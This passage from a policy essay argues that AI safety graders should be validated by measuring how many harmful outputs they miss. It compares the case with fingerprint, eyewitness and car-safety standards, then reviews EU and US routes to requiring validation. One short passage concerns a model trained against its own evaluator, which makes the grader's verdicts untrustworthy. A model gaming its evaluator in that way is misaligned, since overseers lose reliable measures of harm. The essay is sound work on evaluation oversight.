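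Progress on fingerprints was slower. In nearly a decade, Quigley-McBride and Blackall count only one more study of the kind that PCAST relied on. Across the wider literature, false-match rates range from under 1% to 18%. It is unclear how much of that range comes from differences in method, because the examiners' standard procedure specifies the order of steps but not how many matching features an identification requires. An error rate for "fingerprint examiners" therefore leaves out part of the method, as does an error rate for "GPT-4.1 as a judge" reported without the prompt.

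It is unknown whether fewer innocent people now face false matches. The studies mostly use clearer prints than those from crime scenes, and the examiners know they are being tested. Criminal Legal News' *Zombie Forensics* reports that discredited methods, including bitemark comparison, still appear in American courtrooms.

Weak enforcement seems to be part of the reason. PCAST could only advise, and US forensic laboratories don't have to follow the field's published standards. *Forensic Evidence* also describes how the Attorney General disbanded the national commission that had been writing recommendations. Car safety, by contrast, had mandatory standards. Weidinger and colleagues cite a government estimate that about 614,000 lives were saved in the US between 1960 and 2012, and the campaigner Ralph Nader credited much of the earlier progress to the enforcement of those standards. They applied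 to cars rather than to test methods, so this is only indirect evidence for validation.

### The case against

**The science is immature.** Apollo Research's *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (2024) describes how a field matures before it is "ready for law", and compares evaluation with the early days of aviation, whose safety standards gained statistical backing only after about 1960. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that standards for external testing are still new and qualified assessors few, so requiring such testing under the EU Code would use up limited resources without clear benefit.

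This is a good argument against writing one pass mark for every evaluator into law, but a weaker one against making teams measure their own evaluators. Counting the harmful outputs a grader misses requires only a written policy and people to apply it, not a settled theory of harm. Eyewitness research is a useful comparison. About a third of real witnesses pick out someone known to be innocent, even when the police follow best practice. Quigley-McBride and Blackall still rate the field above fingerprints for validity, because it has well-defined procedures and many studies of how those procedures affect errors.

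Four weeks of labelling is a long time if a developer releases a model every two months, but an unchanged evaluator doesn't always need a full study for each new model. ICH's guideline allows a laboratory to shorten validation when it applies an established procedure to a new product and can justify the shorter version. For an evaluator that has already passed a full study, the shorter version could be the test of 59 harmful samples. If a quarter of the answers drawn out by attacks are harmful, finding 59 means labelling about 236 outputs, which would take three people about half a week and cost about $3,500. The version of the test that allows two misses would take about a week.

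If the developer trained the model against the evaluator and has no time for a full study, people should review a sample of the outputs, and the developer should rely on their verdicts.

**Compliance can replace judgement.** A team that has passed its tests may stop looking for problems, and a rule can stay in place after the evidence for it has weakened. Researchers once advised police to show witnesses photographs one at a time. A large field study later found little difference from showing them together, but many American police departments still show them one at a time. The lobby paper criticises another kind of box-ticking, a draft requirement that evaluation teams include people with qualifications such as PhDs, without evidence that these improve the work.

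This objection seems the hardest to answer fully. Requiring results rather than procedures helps. A team would publish its counts of misses and false alarms on samples that somebody else chose, and explain any departure from the plan. Unaided judgement also has a poor record. *Up to the Courts* describes an expert witness who claimed an error rate of zero because every defendant he had testified against was convicted.

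### Who could require it?

Developers could start validating without waiting for anyone else, and a large company could easily afford it. But they have less incentive than third-party evaluation firms, since an honest study may show that an earlier safety claim was too strong. Third-party firms have more reason to validate because they sell credible results, and they could refuse to report a harm rate from an evaluator that has no validation file. Demand for these firms may soon rise. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

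Accreditation could make the requirement routine. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires them to validate methods they have developed or modified. If an AI testing firm sought accreditation under it, an outside assessor would examine how the firm had validated its evaluators. Under the standard, the extent of validation depends on how a method will be used, so the assessor would need to know enough about language models to judge whether the firm's pass mark was reasonable or just convenient for the firm.

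The European Commission could act more directly, since the AI Act lets it request information from model providers and run its own evaluations. It could ask a company that relies on the EU Code for its graders' error rates as evidence of internal validity. This would also avoid the dispute over external testing, because the Commission would ask for the same evidence whether the company or an outside firm ran the grader.

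In the US, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate in September for mandatory independent audits and safety standards set by the government. Three bills pending in December would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, but they differ in who does the testing:

| Bill | Who tests | Where a validation rule could fit |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | A condition for recognising those organisations |
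| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations, with government approval needed before release | The evidence required for approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The government's own safety standards |

The last column contains suggestions, not provisions of the bills. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. That would be enough time to validate the evaluators government staff would use, if somebody started collecting the labels now.
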